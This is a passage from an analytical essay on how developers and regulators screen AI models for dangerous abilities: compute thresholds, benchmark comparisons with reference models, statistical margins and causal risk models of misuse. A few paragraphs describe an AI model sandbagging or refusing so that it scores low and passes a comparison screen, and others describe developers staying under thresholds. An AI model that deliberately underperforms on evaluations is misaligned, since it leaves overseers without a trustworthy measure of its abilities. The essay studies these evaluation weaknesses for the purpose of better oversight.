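Training compute excludes the computation an AI model uses to answer, known as inference. Many models do better if they reason longer or make several attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that compensates with more inference. That saving would equal about four years of algorithmic progress at the threefold rate. Yet *Beyond Training* finds that all the existing threshold regimes it covers attach duties to training compute and none to inference. A rule on inference would be harder to write, because developers do not know in advance how much computation users will pay for. The expense of inference does limit some attackers, because they would have to pay it for every task.

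Fine-tuning can also make an AI model more capable while adding little compute. Heim and Koessler put it at around 1% of the compute used in the main training run, and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. The EU includes this compute in its total, but that makes little difference. A model trained with 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations stays under the EU's threshold after fine-tuning that adds 1%, even if the fine-tuning has made it as capable as one trained with five times the compute. Heim and Koessler would exclude fine-tuning from the total, partly because other companies fine-tune the same model many times after its release. They also doubt that such techniques could make a model outperform several generations of larger ones.

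That judgement dates from 2024 and has become harder to rely on. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the screen but concedes that models like OpenAI's o1, which reason at length before answering, may be weakening the link between training compute and ability. It proposes also counting the compute used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or even in inference.

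A developer could also use these gaps deliberately. *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how to reach the most advanced abilities while staying under a threshold. Besides heavy inference, a developer can fine-tune a smaller AI model, reuse parts of existing models or expand one that is already trained. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds distillation (training one AI model on the outputs of another) and splitting a training run across reporting boundaries. It also notes that regulators in the jurisdictions it covers rely on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them. Outside verification, an advantage Heim and Koessler claim for compute, is therefore possible in principle but not yet in use.

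Specialised AI models fall far below the compute thresholds set for general-purpose ones. Biological design tools, which perform narrow tasks such as predicting a protein's structure, generally need about a hundredth of the training compute of a general-purpose model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10²³ operations cost about $70,000, which many laboratories could afford, so a threshold low enough to cover dangerous tools would also cover many harmless ones. Compute might not even rank these tools correctly by danger, since data quality matters more for them and researchers know little about how their abilities grow with compute. The American order set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and by July 2024 outside researchers estimated that one model had crossed it. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology. Some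 developers check what a model was trained on and exempt small models only if they have no such specialised purpose, which seems a better way to screen these tools.

### Whether the filter is worth keeping

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the language model developer Cohere, argues against using training compute to screen models for risk. Cohere argues that thresholds work well in fields such as medicine, where low birth weight has a clear and well-documented relationship to harm. Compute has no such relationship to a model's risk, because better data, better architectures and later optimisation all make models more capable without more compute. Cohere warns that developers may game the threshold and that regulators may spend their effort on large models that are no more dangerous than smaller ones.

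Cohere's main evidence is that small AI models often beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. These comparisons are limited evidence about compute because they are based on parameter counts, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little. The smaller model in each pair is also newer, so the result may reflect progress over time more than a weak link between compute and ability at any one time. Such progress would still be a problem for a fixed threshold. Cohere also thought it unlikely that any existing model met the current thresholds. That was reasonable for the American threshold but, by Heim and Koessler's figures, wrong for the European one.

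Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. The Institute for Law and AI's article describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and recommends a mechanism for updating it. Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which AI models to examine, and the results of that examination to decide which safeguards the models need. Among the critics, Cohere suggests dynamic thresholds and additional measures as possible remedies. The two sides agree more about AI models above the threshold, where a mistake leads to an unnecessary test, than about those below it, where a mistake leaves a model untested when it should have been tested.

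Transformer responds that testing everything would be worse. Without a compute threshold, every new AI model would need expensive evaluations that large companies could afford but many start-ups could not. Regulators might catch a few more dangerous models, but this would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose no risk.

Under the invented figures used earlier, a direct test costs $2 million, less than a third of the $7 million compute bill for a run of 10²⁵ operations. A run of 3.7 × 10²³ operations would cost about $260,000 at the same prices, so the test would cost nearly eight times as much as the compute.

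The harm that a dangerous AI model can do does not shrink with its training budget. If the loss would be $10 billion and a test would avert half of it, a $2 million test is worth running whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 2,500. Skipping the test for all models below the compute threshold is therefore justified only if fewer than 1 in 2,500 of them are dangerous. That was easier to believe when models at the threshold were among the most advanced, and it becomes less plausible each year that algorithms improve and the threshold stays the same.

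A regulator also has options between a full test and no test. Transformer mentions versions of SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, that would have covered AI models with abilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. A regulator could require developers of models just below the threshold to run automated benchmarks, and reserve the expensive tests for models that score well. Small firms could afford the benchmarks, and the regulator would have some evidence about models that the compute filter had cleared.

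## Comparing a new AI model with one already tested

A benchmark score is little help in judging danger without something to compare it with. Developers usually compare it with the score of a reference model, as Alder's maker did with Birch when it excluded the cyber hazard. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment and thinks it can usually clear AI models that are behind the most advanced ones.

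Published rules for comparing a new AI model with a reference differ mainly in whether that reference is a fixed score, a particular earlier model, or the best models available at the time.

### Fixed limits for developers behind the frontier

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has published a template policy for developers who are well behind the leading companies. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a developer can treat an AI model as safe from catastrophic risk if it meets three conditions:

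- It scores below a set limit on every one of several general benchmarks, such as tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores below a set limit on every benchmark related to a hazard, such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks.
- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the limits blank but lists other scores as a guide. On BioLP-Bench, a test of how well an AI model understands laboratory protocols, the average expert scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33% and its GPT-4o scored 20%. METR wants the limits to be significantly below the scores of both the experts and the reference models, so a developer might choose 10% or 15%.

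If an AI model fails any condition, the developer starts a fuller evaluation process, which it repeats every six months and after a fourfold increase in effective compute. One high score is enough to trigger this process, so METR's screen should miss fewer dangerous models than OpenAI's cyber screen, which a model triggered only by passing all three benchmarks. Suppose again that each of three benchmarks catches 95% of dangerous models and that their misses are independent. OpenAI's screen would then miss about one dangerous model in seven, while METR's would miss 0.05³, or one in 8,000. The real advantage is smaller, because a model that refuses dangerous questions on one benchmark will probably refuse them on all three.

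The template suggests limits below the best scores of early 2024. Setting them this low is cautious, but the screen will become less useful as algorithms improve and even small, cheap AI models exceed the limits. The developer will then have to either run the fuller evaluation or raise the limits. The template allows changes to the limits if a committee approves them and the developer publishes them.

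### The European rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) allows a company to treat a new AI model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a particular earlier model, the "safe reference model", one risk at a time. Signatories listed on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter that contains this rule.

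The reference model must have been through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. The company also needs enough information about the reference model, which the Code assumes it has for its own models. For another company's model, the Code requires access to everything a full assessment would need, including the parameters. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

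The new AI model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, for example in architecture, tools or safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

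The company must also allow a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement error.

The date condition allows older AI models that nobody has assessed under the Code to serve as reference models. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with precautionary safeguards in May 2025, could be one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the Code, instead presumes that an AI model is dangerous if it performs about as well as Opus 4 on biology benchmarks. The two uses are compatible because a reference model can be safe under the Code thanks to its safeguards, and a new model with weaker safeguards would fail the third condition.

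The "similarly safe or safer" status mainly reduces outside scrutiny of a company. The company need not bring in independent evaluators before release, give them free access to the AI model afterwards, or publish a summary of its report. If the status covers every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly update to the AI Office. The Code does not explicitly excuse the company from its own evaluations, although METR interprets the rule in its 2025 template as permitting "lighter-touch" ones. Of the five conditions for a justified exclusion, an independent check is the easiest to meet, and this rule removes much of it. The AI Office still receives the company's justification for the comparison.

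A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that it is more dangerous than the company thought. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. This deadline, which seems long given how quickly AI models improve, applies only to the exemptions. If the company has reason to believe that its case for the new model's safety no longer holds, it must update its report within a "reasonable" time, and it cannot keep the model on the market if the risk is unacceptable. Under the Code, one such reason is a serious incident involving a similar AI model, which can be the reference itself.

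### Microsoft's comparison with the best AI models

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's document, describes a "leading indicator assessment". Staff run benchmarks for six general abilities that Microsoft regards as precursors of dangerous ones:

- general reasoning
- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
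- autonomy, planning and tool use
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft applies the screen to every AI model that falls under frontier AI laws such as the EU AI Act, and to any AI model it fine-tunes with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Staff run the benchmarks during and after the main training run, after later training, before release, and then at least every six months. An AI model "demonstrating frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment, which includes attempts to draw out its full ability in each hazard category.

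The current text does not define "frontier capabilities", so outsiders cannot tell what score triggers the deeper assessment. The framework's first version, from February 2025, defined the term as a "significant jump" beyond the best existing performance in one of the six abilities, or performance beyond the best in most of them. Under that definition, an AI model that only equalled the best in the world would not have needed the deeper assessment. This was reasonable while the best AI models were safe. If the definition were applied literally today, a model could match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for cyber-attacks, and still not need the deeper assessment. Microsoft would probably not apply it that way, and the Code it has signed would require evaluations in any case.

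The 2026 version widened the screen's scope. The 2025 version automatically covered only AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (European law starts at 10²⁵), although staff also had to include any model they expected to have frontier capabilities. But Microsoft dropped its commitment to repeat the deeper assessment every six months and now repeats it only when a released model's risk profile materially changes. It therefore has to rely on the six-monthly benchmarks alone to detect most changes.

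### Whether general scores track dangerous ability

Comparing AI models on general benchmarks assumes that a model with lower scores in subjects such as mathematics and reasoning is also worse at dangerous tasks. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks of basic abilities that "correlate strongly" with performance in specialised fields, but gives no figures for the correlation. It also warns that two models can do equally well on general tests while one is better in a narrow field relevant to a threat.

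The assumption is plausible because planning an attack draws on the same knowledge and reasoning as other difficult work. The scores METR prints partly support it. OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on both MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (91.8% against 85.7%), and BioLP-Bench (33% against 20%). But other scores in the same template do not fit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-4o on MMLU but 10 points lower on SimpleQA, another test of factual knowledge, so even general benchmarks can rank the same two models differently. On eyeballvul, a test of finding security flaws in software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.1%, slightly below the 14.1% of Claude 3 Opus, an older and generally weaker model. A one-point gap may be chance, and a handful of scores cannot show how strong the correlation is.

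Even a strong correlation between general scores and dangerous ability would not justify every comparison. Suppose the correlation across AI models is 0.9 and both measures follow a bell curve. A new model with the same general score as the reference model has a 50% chance of having greater dangerous ability than the reference model. If its general score is one standard deviation lower (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread), the chance falls to about 7%. At two standard deviations lower, it is about 0.2%.

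Comparison therefore works well when the new AI model is far behind the reference model, which is the case METR's template covers. It gives much weaker evidence when the new model only equals the reference, which the European rule also allows. The European rule compensates by requiring benchmarks relevant to the particular risk and a search for other differences between the models. Microsoft's screen instead uses general benchmarks, which Microsoft considers the most useful early warning for now, though it intends to move towards measuring dangerous abilities more directly.

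Hazard-specific benchmarks only partly solve the problem. METR notes that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to real-world harm. A comparison does not need a full mapping, since it only requires that the AI model with the lower score be less dangerous. However, the lower-scoring model can still be more dangerous if the benchmark misses a relevant ability. For example, a benchmark of written biology questions will not detect that a new AI model is better at guiding someone through laboratory work from photographs.

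If the reference model is far below the capability threshold, a new AI model can be somewhat more capable and still be safe. The Frontier Model Forum accepts modest increases in that case because even a large measurement error would not put the new model near the threshold. If the reference model is close to the threshold, a small rise in a benchmark score could correspond to a meaningful rise in danger.

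### How much two scores can differ by chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that testers could have asked, so an AI model's score partly depends on which questions they chose. If two AI models each have a true accuracy of p and each answers n separate questions, the 95% margin on the difference between their scores is approximately

1.96 × √(2 × p(1 − p)/n).

If two models each answer 100 questions with an accuracy of about 60%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is 1.96 × √(0.48/100), or about 14 percentage points. Two equally capable models could easily score 55% and 65%.

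Suppose the new AI model is truly better, at 65% against 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35)/0.05² ≈ 1,470

questions for each model, or roughly 1,500. With 100 questions each, the chance of detecting the rise is only about 11%.

Developers can reduce the margin of error by giving both AI models the same questions. Some questions are hard for every model and others are easy, but this variation affects both scores equally, so it cancels out. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong contribute to the difference. If the share of such questions is d, the margin becomes 1.96 × √(d/n). For two unrelated models with 60% accuracy, d would be 48%. If d is 20%, the margin with 100 questions falls to about 9 points, and about 620 questions are enough to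 detect the 5-point rise.

| Number of questions | Margin, separate questions | Margin, same questions | Chance that a model 5 points better scores no higher, separate questions | The same chance, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 9 points | 25% | 16% |
| 500 | 6 points | 4 points | 5% | 0.7% |
| 1,500 | 4 points | 2 points | 0.2% | below 0.01% |

(The figures for the same questions assume that the two AI models disagree on 20% of them.)

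The answers to reused questions may end up in training data. If the new AI model was trained on them, it scores too high and the developer runs an unnecessary test. If only the reference model was trained on them, the error is dangerous. For example, a reference with a true accuracy of 60% might score 70%, and a new model with a true accuracy of 68% would look weaker even though it is more accurate.

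These margins make the European phrase "within a negligible margin of error" hard to apply. If a company requires that no score be higher than the reference model's, an equally capable model has about an even chance of passing each benchmark and about a 3% chance of passing five independent ones. If the company requires only that no increase be statistically significant, it can make passing easier by using fewer questions, because small tests rarely produce significant results.

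A better rule would require evidence that any increase is small. The developer would choose a tolerance in advance, say 5 points, and clear the AI model only if the top of the 95% range for the difference is below it. If both models' true score is 60%, an 80% chance of passing takes about 1,500 separate questions per model. A developer could not clear a model just because a short benchmark showed no difference. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, does not prescribe such a rule, but it requires scientific rigour in these benchmarks and gives large samples and measured statistical power as ways to show it.

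### Scores that hide a difference

More questions do not help if the benchmark no longer separates strong AI models from weak ones. When the reference model scores 97%, a far more capable model can gain at most 3 points, which the developer may dismiss as a minor increase. Microsoft therefore uses a benchmark only if the best AI models typically score below 70%. This means the developer has to replace benchmarks often and run the reference model again on each new one. New benchmarks also tend to be small. The one OpenAI built for Astra had 20 problems. If two models each had a 60% chance of solving each of 20 problems independently, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about 30 points.

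New tools and modalities (kinds of input or output, such as images) may need separate assessment even if an AI model looks weaker on traditional benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum gives computer use and extended reasoning as examples. Suppose Birch could only answer questions, while Alder can run software for hours without supervision. Alder's lower scores on cyber questions would then be a poor reason to exclude the cyber hazard. The Forum advises asking experts in the field whether the new ability removes an obstacle for attackers. Often it does not, and the Forum thinks basic computer use or the ability to read longer documents might need no extra tests.

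The European rule covers this case through its conditions on new routes to harm and on other differences. The comparison is also between individual versions of an AI model, and versions with different tools count as separate. A company therefore can't clear a version with internet access by comparing only the version without it. But these conditions cover only the differences the company knows about and the harms it can foresee.

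An AI model may also score low because it refuses to answer or sandbags (deliberately underperforms). This is especially serious in a comparison because a low score clears the model. Suppose a new AI model could answer 70% of the questions and the reference model scored 60%. If the new model refuses or deliberately fails 15% of the questions it could answer, it scores 59.5% and passes.

Counting refusals as correct, as OpenAI does for its thresholds, helps only if the developer does this for the new model and counts the reference model's refusals as wrong. Counting the reference model's refusals as correct would raise the score that the new model has to stay below. This scoring does not catch sandbagging, which produces wrong answers that look ordinary. The European benchmarks must meet the Code's standard for elicitation, which requires companies to minimise the risk of sandbagging, for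 example by fine-tuning the AI model or allowing it more computation. METR's template for less advanced developers mentions such efforts mainly for tests in which the AI model uses tools.

Developers can also create a false difference by accident. The scores METR lists for OpenAI's AI models on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, use the most common of 32 answers to each question. A developer that based its limit on those scores but gave its own AI model only one attempt at each question would probably underestimate that model's ability.

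### Drift when each AI model is compared with the last

A chain of comparisons can fail even if each comparison looks sound. Suppose a company fully assesses an AI model that scores 60% on a benchmark, then releases four more, each with a true score 5 points higher than the last. It compares each new model with its predecessor, using 100 fresh questions per model in each comparison, and orders a full assessment only if the increase is statistically significant. There is about a 60% chance that it never orders another full assessment, even though the fourth new model scores 20 points higher than the original. If the company compared those two models directly, it would have about an 88% chance of detecting the increase.

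METR's fixed limits prevent this drift unless the developer keeps raising them. Anthropic's former fourfold rule also prevented it by counting from the last full assessment. Microsoft's 2025 definition was more exposed to drift because its reference point was the industry's best performance, which rises whether or not anyone has shown the newest AI models to be safe.

The European rule appears to prevent drift, though not explicitly. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full risk assessment. If a company was allowed to skip part of the assessment for a second AI model because it was similar to the first, the second has arguably not completed it and cannot be the reference for a third. The company would then have to compare the third model with the first, so minor increases could not add up unnoticed. The rule on lost references supports this reading, because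 it requires the company to go back and complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment.

A company could argue the opposite. The Code requires the full process before any model goes on the market, including one that is "similarly safe or safer", and the exemption from outside evaluation is part of that process. On this reading, the second model has completed everything the Code required, its risks are acceptable, and the AI Office has its report. It could therefore be the reference for the third, and the third for a fourth, with no outside evaluator examining any model after the first. The company would still have to show that there were no other reasonable grounds for concern, but it would not have to add up the increases since the first model.

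The first, stricter reading fits the purpose of the rule better, and the Code includes an instruction to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. Adding a sentence to the Code stating that an AI model cleared by comparison cannot itself be a reference would settle the question. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could adopt the stricter reading without waiting for a revision of the Code.

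## Excluding a hazard by modelling the steps to harm

Comparing a new AI model with a reference model can show that the new one is probably no more dangerous, but not how much harm either could do. To estimate that, analysts use causal risk models, which put a probability on each step to harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide the work into building scenarios and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. They think most published work on AI does only one of these, with companies either measuring abilities without tracing how those abilities would cause harm, or describing a path to harm without estimating its probability.

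For deliberate misuse, the calculation usually takes this form:

expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

If an attack requires several steps, its chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. An AI model can raise any of these chances, for example by helping an attacker past a difficult step. It might also increase the number of attempts, by letting one person make ten in the time that one used to take or by attracting people who would not otherwise have tried.

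### Small gains at every step

Suppose an attack has five necessary steps and an attacker without AI has a 50% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. An AI model that raises the chance at each step to 70% raises the total to 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, more than five times as high.

| Chance at each step | Chance of completing all five | Compared with no AI |
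|---|---|---|
| 50% (no AI) | 3.1% | – |
| 60% | 7.8% | 2.5 times |
| 70% | 16.8% | 5.4 times |
| 80% | 32.8% | 10.5 times |
| 90% | 59.0% | 18.9 times |

A developer that tested each step separately might see nothing alarming. For example, if it escalated only when the AI model added at least 25 percentage points at some step, a model that added 20 points at all five steps would pass every test.

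The other factors compound in the same way. If 20 attackers each make five attempts a year and each success causes $2 million in damage, the expected harm is about $6 million a year without AI and $34 million with it. If the AI model also multiplies each of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success by 1.4, the expected harm reaches $92 million a year, almost 15 times the figure without AI.

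A large relative increase doesn't always mean a large risk. If the chance of success at each step rises from 5% to 7%, the overall chance also rises by a factor of 5.4, but only from about 3 in 10 million to 17 in 10 million. Whether that matters depends on how many people try and how much harm one success would do.

### When the steps are correlated

The 3.1% figure is based on the assumption that success at one step is independent of success at the next. Real attackers differ in skill, money and patience, so those who get through the first step are more likely than average to get through the second.

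Suppose half of the attackers are skilled and have a 90% chance at each step, while the other half are unskilled and have a 10% chance. The average at each step is still 50%, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker completes all five steps is 29.5%, because the skilled half succeed 59% of the time. An analyst who multiplied the averages would underestimate this chance by a factor of nine.

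The same analyst would overestimate what the AI model adds. If the model raises unskilled attackers' chance of success at each step from 10% to 50% and doesn't help skilled attackers, the average at each step rises to 70%, as before. But the overall chance of completing every step rises only from 29.5% to 31.1%, because few unskilled attackers complete them all even with a 50% chance at each.

| How the steps are related | Total without AI (50% average) | Total with AI (70% average) | Increase |
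|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.1% | 16.8% | 5.4 times |
| Half the attackers skilled, half unskilled | 29.5% | 31.1% | 1.05 times |
| An attacker who passes one step passes all | 50% | 70% | 1.4 times |

The result also depends on which attackers the AI model helps. If it instead took the skilled attackers to 100% and the unskilled ones to 40%, the average would again be 70%, but the total would be 50.5%.

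Skills can also be negatively correlated, which is the most worrying case for a developer who wants to exclude a hazard. Suppose an attack has two steps, and half of the attackers can do only the first while the other half can do only the second. Multiplying the average success rates for the two steps gives 25%, but nobody can complete the attack. An AI model that supplies one of the missing skills would raise the success rate from zero to 50%, while an analyst working from the averages would expect it only to double from 25%.

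The remedy is to estimate the chance of success at each step only for the attackers who have completed the earlier ones. In the skilled and unskilled example, those chances are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%, and their product is the correct 29.5%. Such estimates are hard to make because experts must imagine a group that changes at every step. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies between steps.

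### Two ways to exclude a hazard

A developer can use a causal risk model to argue that the total risk is negligible even when every input is set to its highest plausible value, as nuclear analysts do. This estimate quickly becomes very pessimistic as the number of steps grows. Suppose the best estimate of the chance of success at each of five steps is 10%, and the highest plausible value is 30%. With 100 attempts a year, the best estimates imply one success in a thousand years, while the highest values imply 243 times as many, or about one every four years. A developer who needs the risk to be below one success in a century could therefore exclude the hazard using the best estimates but not using the highest values.

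The alternative is a bottleneck argument, also called an inability argument, in which the developer shows that one necessary step remains infeasible, as Alder's maker did with troubleshooting. If at most 0.1% of attempts get past that step, at most 0.1% can succeed overall, so the developer doesn't have to estimate the other steps. This limit holds even if the steps are correlated, because an attack can't succeed more often than its least likely step.

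However, the 0.1% figure is irrelevant if attackers can bypass the step using a method that works 20% of the time. The developer also has to consider the number of attempts, which is easy to forget when making a bottleneck argument. At 0.1%, 100 attempts a year would produce at most one success every ten years on average, but if cheap AI labour raises the number of attempts to 10,000 a year, there could be ten successes a year.

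### Nine risk models of cyber-attacks

The most detailed published attempt to put numbers into such risk models came from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method in six steps:

- Choose a small set of scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
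- Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the steps of the attack and the damage.
- Estimate all of these for attackers without useful AI, mainly from historical records.
- Choose benchmarks whose scores could indicate how much an AI model helps.
- Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
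- Combine the answers by simulation, drawing each number at random from the range that an expert considers plausible and repeating this many times.

The result is a distribution of yearly damage. In principle, a regulator could compare it with a limit, such as a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage. Because the risk model is linked to benchmarks, a developer can reuse it for a new AI model by entering that model's scores, without consulting the experts again.

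*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, it estimated that attackers using the best AI models of the time would cause more harm than attackers without AI. The largest increase was in amateur phishing. No single factor explained the increases, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

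In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. This is weak grounds for excluding them, because the fall is probably in part an artefact of how the estimates were made. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the rest, the researchers prompted an AI model to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and one human reviewed its estimates. The simulated experts argued that the AI tools of the time could mislead attackers and slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones they had been shown for attackers without AI, which lowers the average when the original range has a long upper tail. For example, if a successful attack usually costs $1 million but costs $100 million one time in ten, the average is $10.9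 million. An estimator who leaves out the rare $100 million case will report that the risk has fallen by about 90%.

In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were higher, in places by more than a factor of ten. Since the choice of estimators can make a tenfold difference, a developer should exclude a hazard only when its estimated risk is far less than a tenth of the limit. Even the step estimates on which the two groups closely agreed may be wrong, because nobody has data that link benchmark scores to the success of real attacks.

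The human panel was also small. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part, and each had to give about 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues estimated that each risk model takes up to a month of part-time work. That is less work than a large laboratory trial but too slow to repeat for every release, so developers can use the method as a screen only if the link to benchmarks works.

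The researchers ran one check on the figures for attackers without AI. They secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer, and a planted error is easier to spot than an honest estimate that is wrong.

These risk models do not give a bounding estimate, because their simplifications cause errors in both directions and nobody knows which errors are larger. The researchers overstated the danger by assuming that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities, whatever its safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. But they also understated it by leaving out entirely new kinds of attack, and the experts gave ranges for average values, which probably misses rare, very large losses. The researchers advise against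 using the exact figures for decisions and offer them as a starting point for criticism.

They defend publishing numbers anyway because people can notice when a number is wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly losses do not change, its builders have to revise it. A developer who predicts a "significant" increase can say that almost any outcome confirms the prediction. This feedback works for common crimes such as phishing, but not for attacks so rare that decades without one would prove little.

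### Estimating in broad bands

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use the nuclear industry's method differently in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They consider precise probabilities misleading for events with no precedent, so they have assessors place each scenario in one of several broad likelihood bands and one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. They would rather cover many possible harms roughly than a few in detail, and defend this as "a mediocre answer to the right question".

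The framework is mainly useful for finding paths to harm that a developer might otherwise leave out. Assessors work through a classification of the AI model's abilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they hold everything else fixed, raise that item to the highest level plausible for the system, and ask what harm becomes possible. They might find, for example, that an AI model with ordinary planning skills becomes dangerous once it has privileged access to a computer network. The framework calls this a bottleneck analysis, but it runs in the opposite direction to a bottleneck argument for exclusion, which looks for a step that stays out of reach.

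Assessors can also examine items in pairs, because two abilities that are harmless alone may be dangerous together. Twenty items form 190 pairs, which a team could check, but also 1,140 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues do not expect anyone to check all the larger groups, and they suggest relying on known threats and experts' ideas instead. A developer can therefore use the framework to add scenarios to its list, but cannot claim that the list is complete.

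Broad bands can also hide how small gains compound. If a band runs from 1% to 10%, a risk that rises more than fivefold, from 1.5% to 8%, stays in the same band. Assessors can reduce this problem by recording their reasons and the estimates for each step, as the framework requires. Under the framework, assessors who disagree re-examine their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate, which makes a mistaken exclusion less likely. The accompanying spreadsheet was still in early user testing when the paper appeared, and the paper does not show that assessors who use it make more accurate estimates.

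### An inability argument for cyber-attacks

A developer who wants to exclude a hazard because a system is unable to cause it has to connect test results to a claim about the real world. One way is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote a template safety case for cyber-attacks for developers to use. Several of them worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute.

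The argument runs downwards from the conclusion:

- The AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it cannot help attackers with even the easiest of the attacks that would cause serious harm.
- It cannot help with those attacks because it performs poorly on proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require the same skills.
- Its poor performance reflects a real lack of ability because the testers made a thorough effort to draw that ability out.

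In the main example, the attacker is a technically minded person with no security expertise, and the target is critical infrastructure. The developer gives a set of hacking exercises to the AI model, or to a person using it. The developer can make the claim only if the results stay below those of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up. To set that threshold, the developer also has to test people at both levels.

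Starting with the easiest attacks saves a great deal of testing, but it assumes that an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This assumption can fail because an attack that is easy for people is not always easy for an AI model. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that AI abilities are uneven, with sophisticated performance in some areas and basic failures in others. An AI model could be useless to a beginner, who can't tell when it is wrong, and still save an expert weeks of work. In the nine cyber risk models, whose estimates may be unreliable, AI also did not consistently help the weaker attackers more. A developer would be safer testing at least one scenario with a skilled attacker before excluding the rest.

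Goemans and colleagues list other ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. Developers under pressure to release may choose tasks that their AI model does badly on. A government's hackers may have private data that would let them get more ability out of the model than the testers did. Outside review helps with the choice of tasks, and setting the threshold well below the dangerous level helps with hidden ability. Neither helps with new kinds of attack, for which no test exists, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to withdraw the AI model if necessary. However, nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

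The template does not use numerical risk limits because its creators thought that linking test scores to such a limit would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet achieve. That caution was reasonable, given how much the estimators in the SaferAI study disagreed. But a claim that an AI model "cannot" help means that it helps too rarely to matter, and what counts as too rarely depends on the number of attempts and the harm from each success. A developer that leaves out these figures is still making assumptions about them. Touzet and colleagues conclude that risk models should supply evidence for safety cases, but that safety cases cannot replace risk models because they are not designed to list every path to harm or estimate the likelihood of harm.

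Developers can no longer use the argument to exclude cyber hazards for the strongest AI models, such as Astra, but they can still use it for weaker models and for other hazards.

### Missing routes and combined AI models

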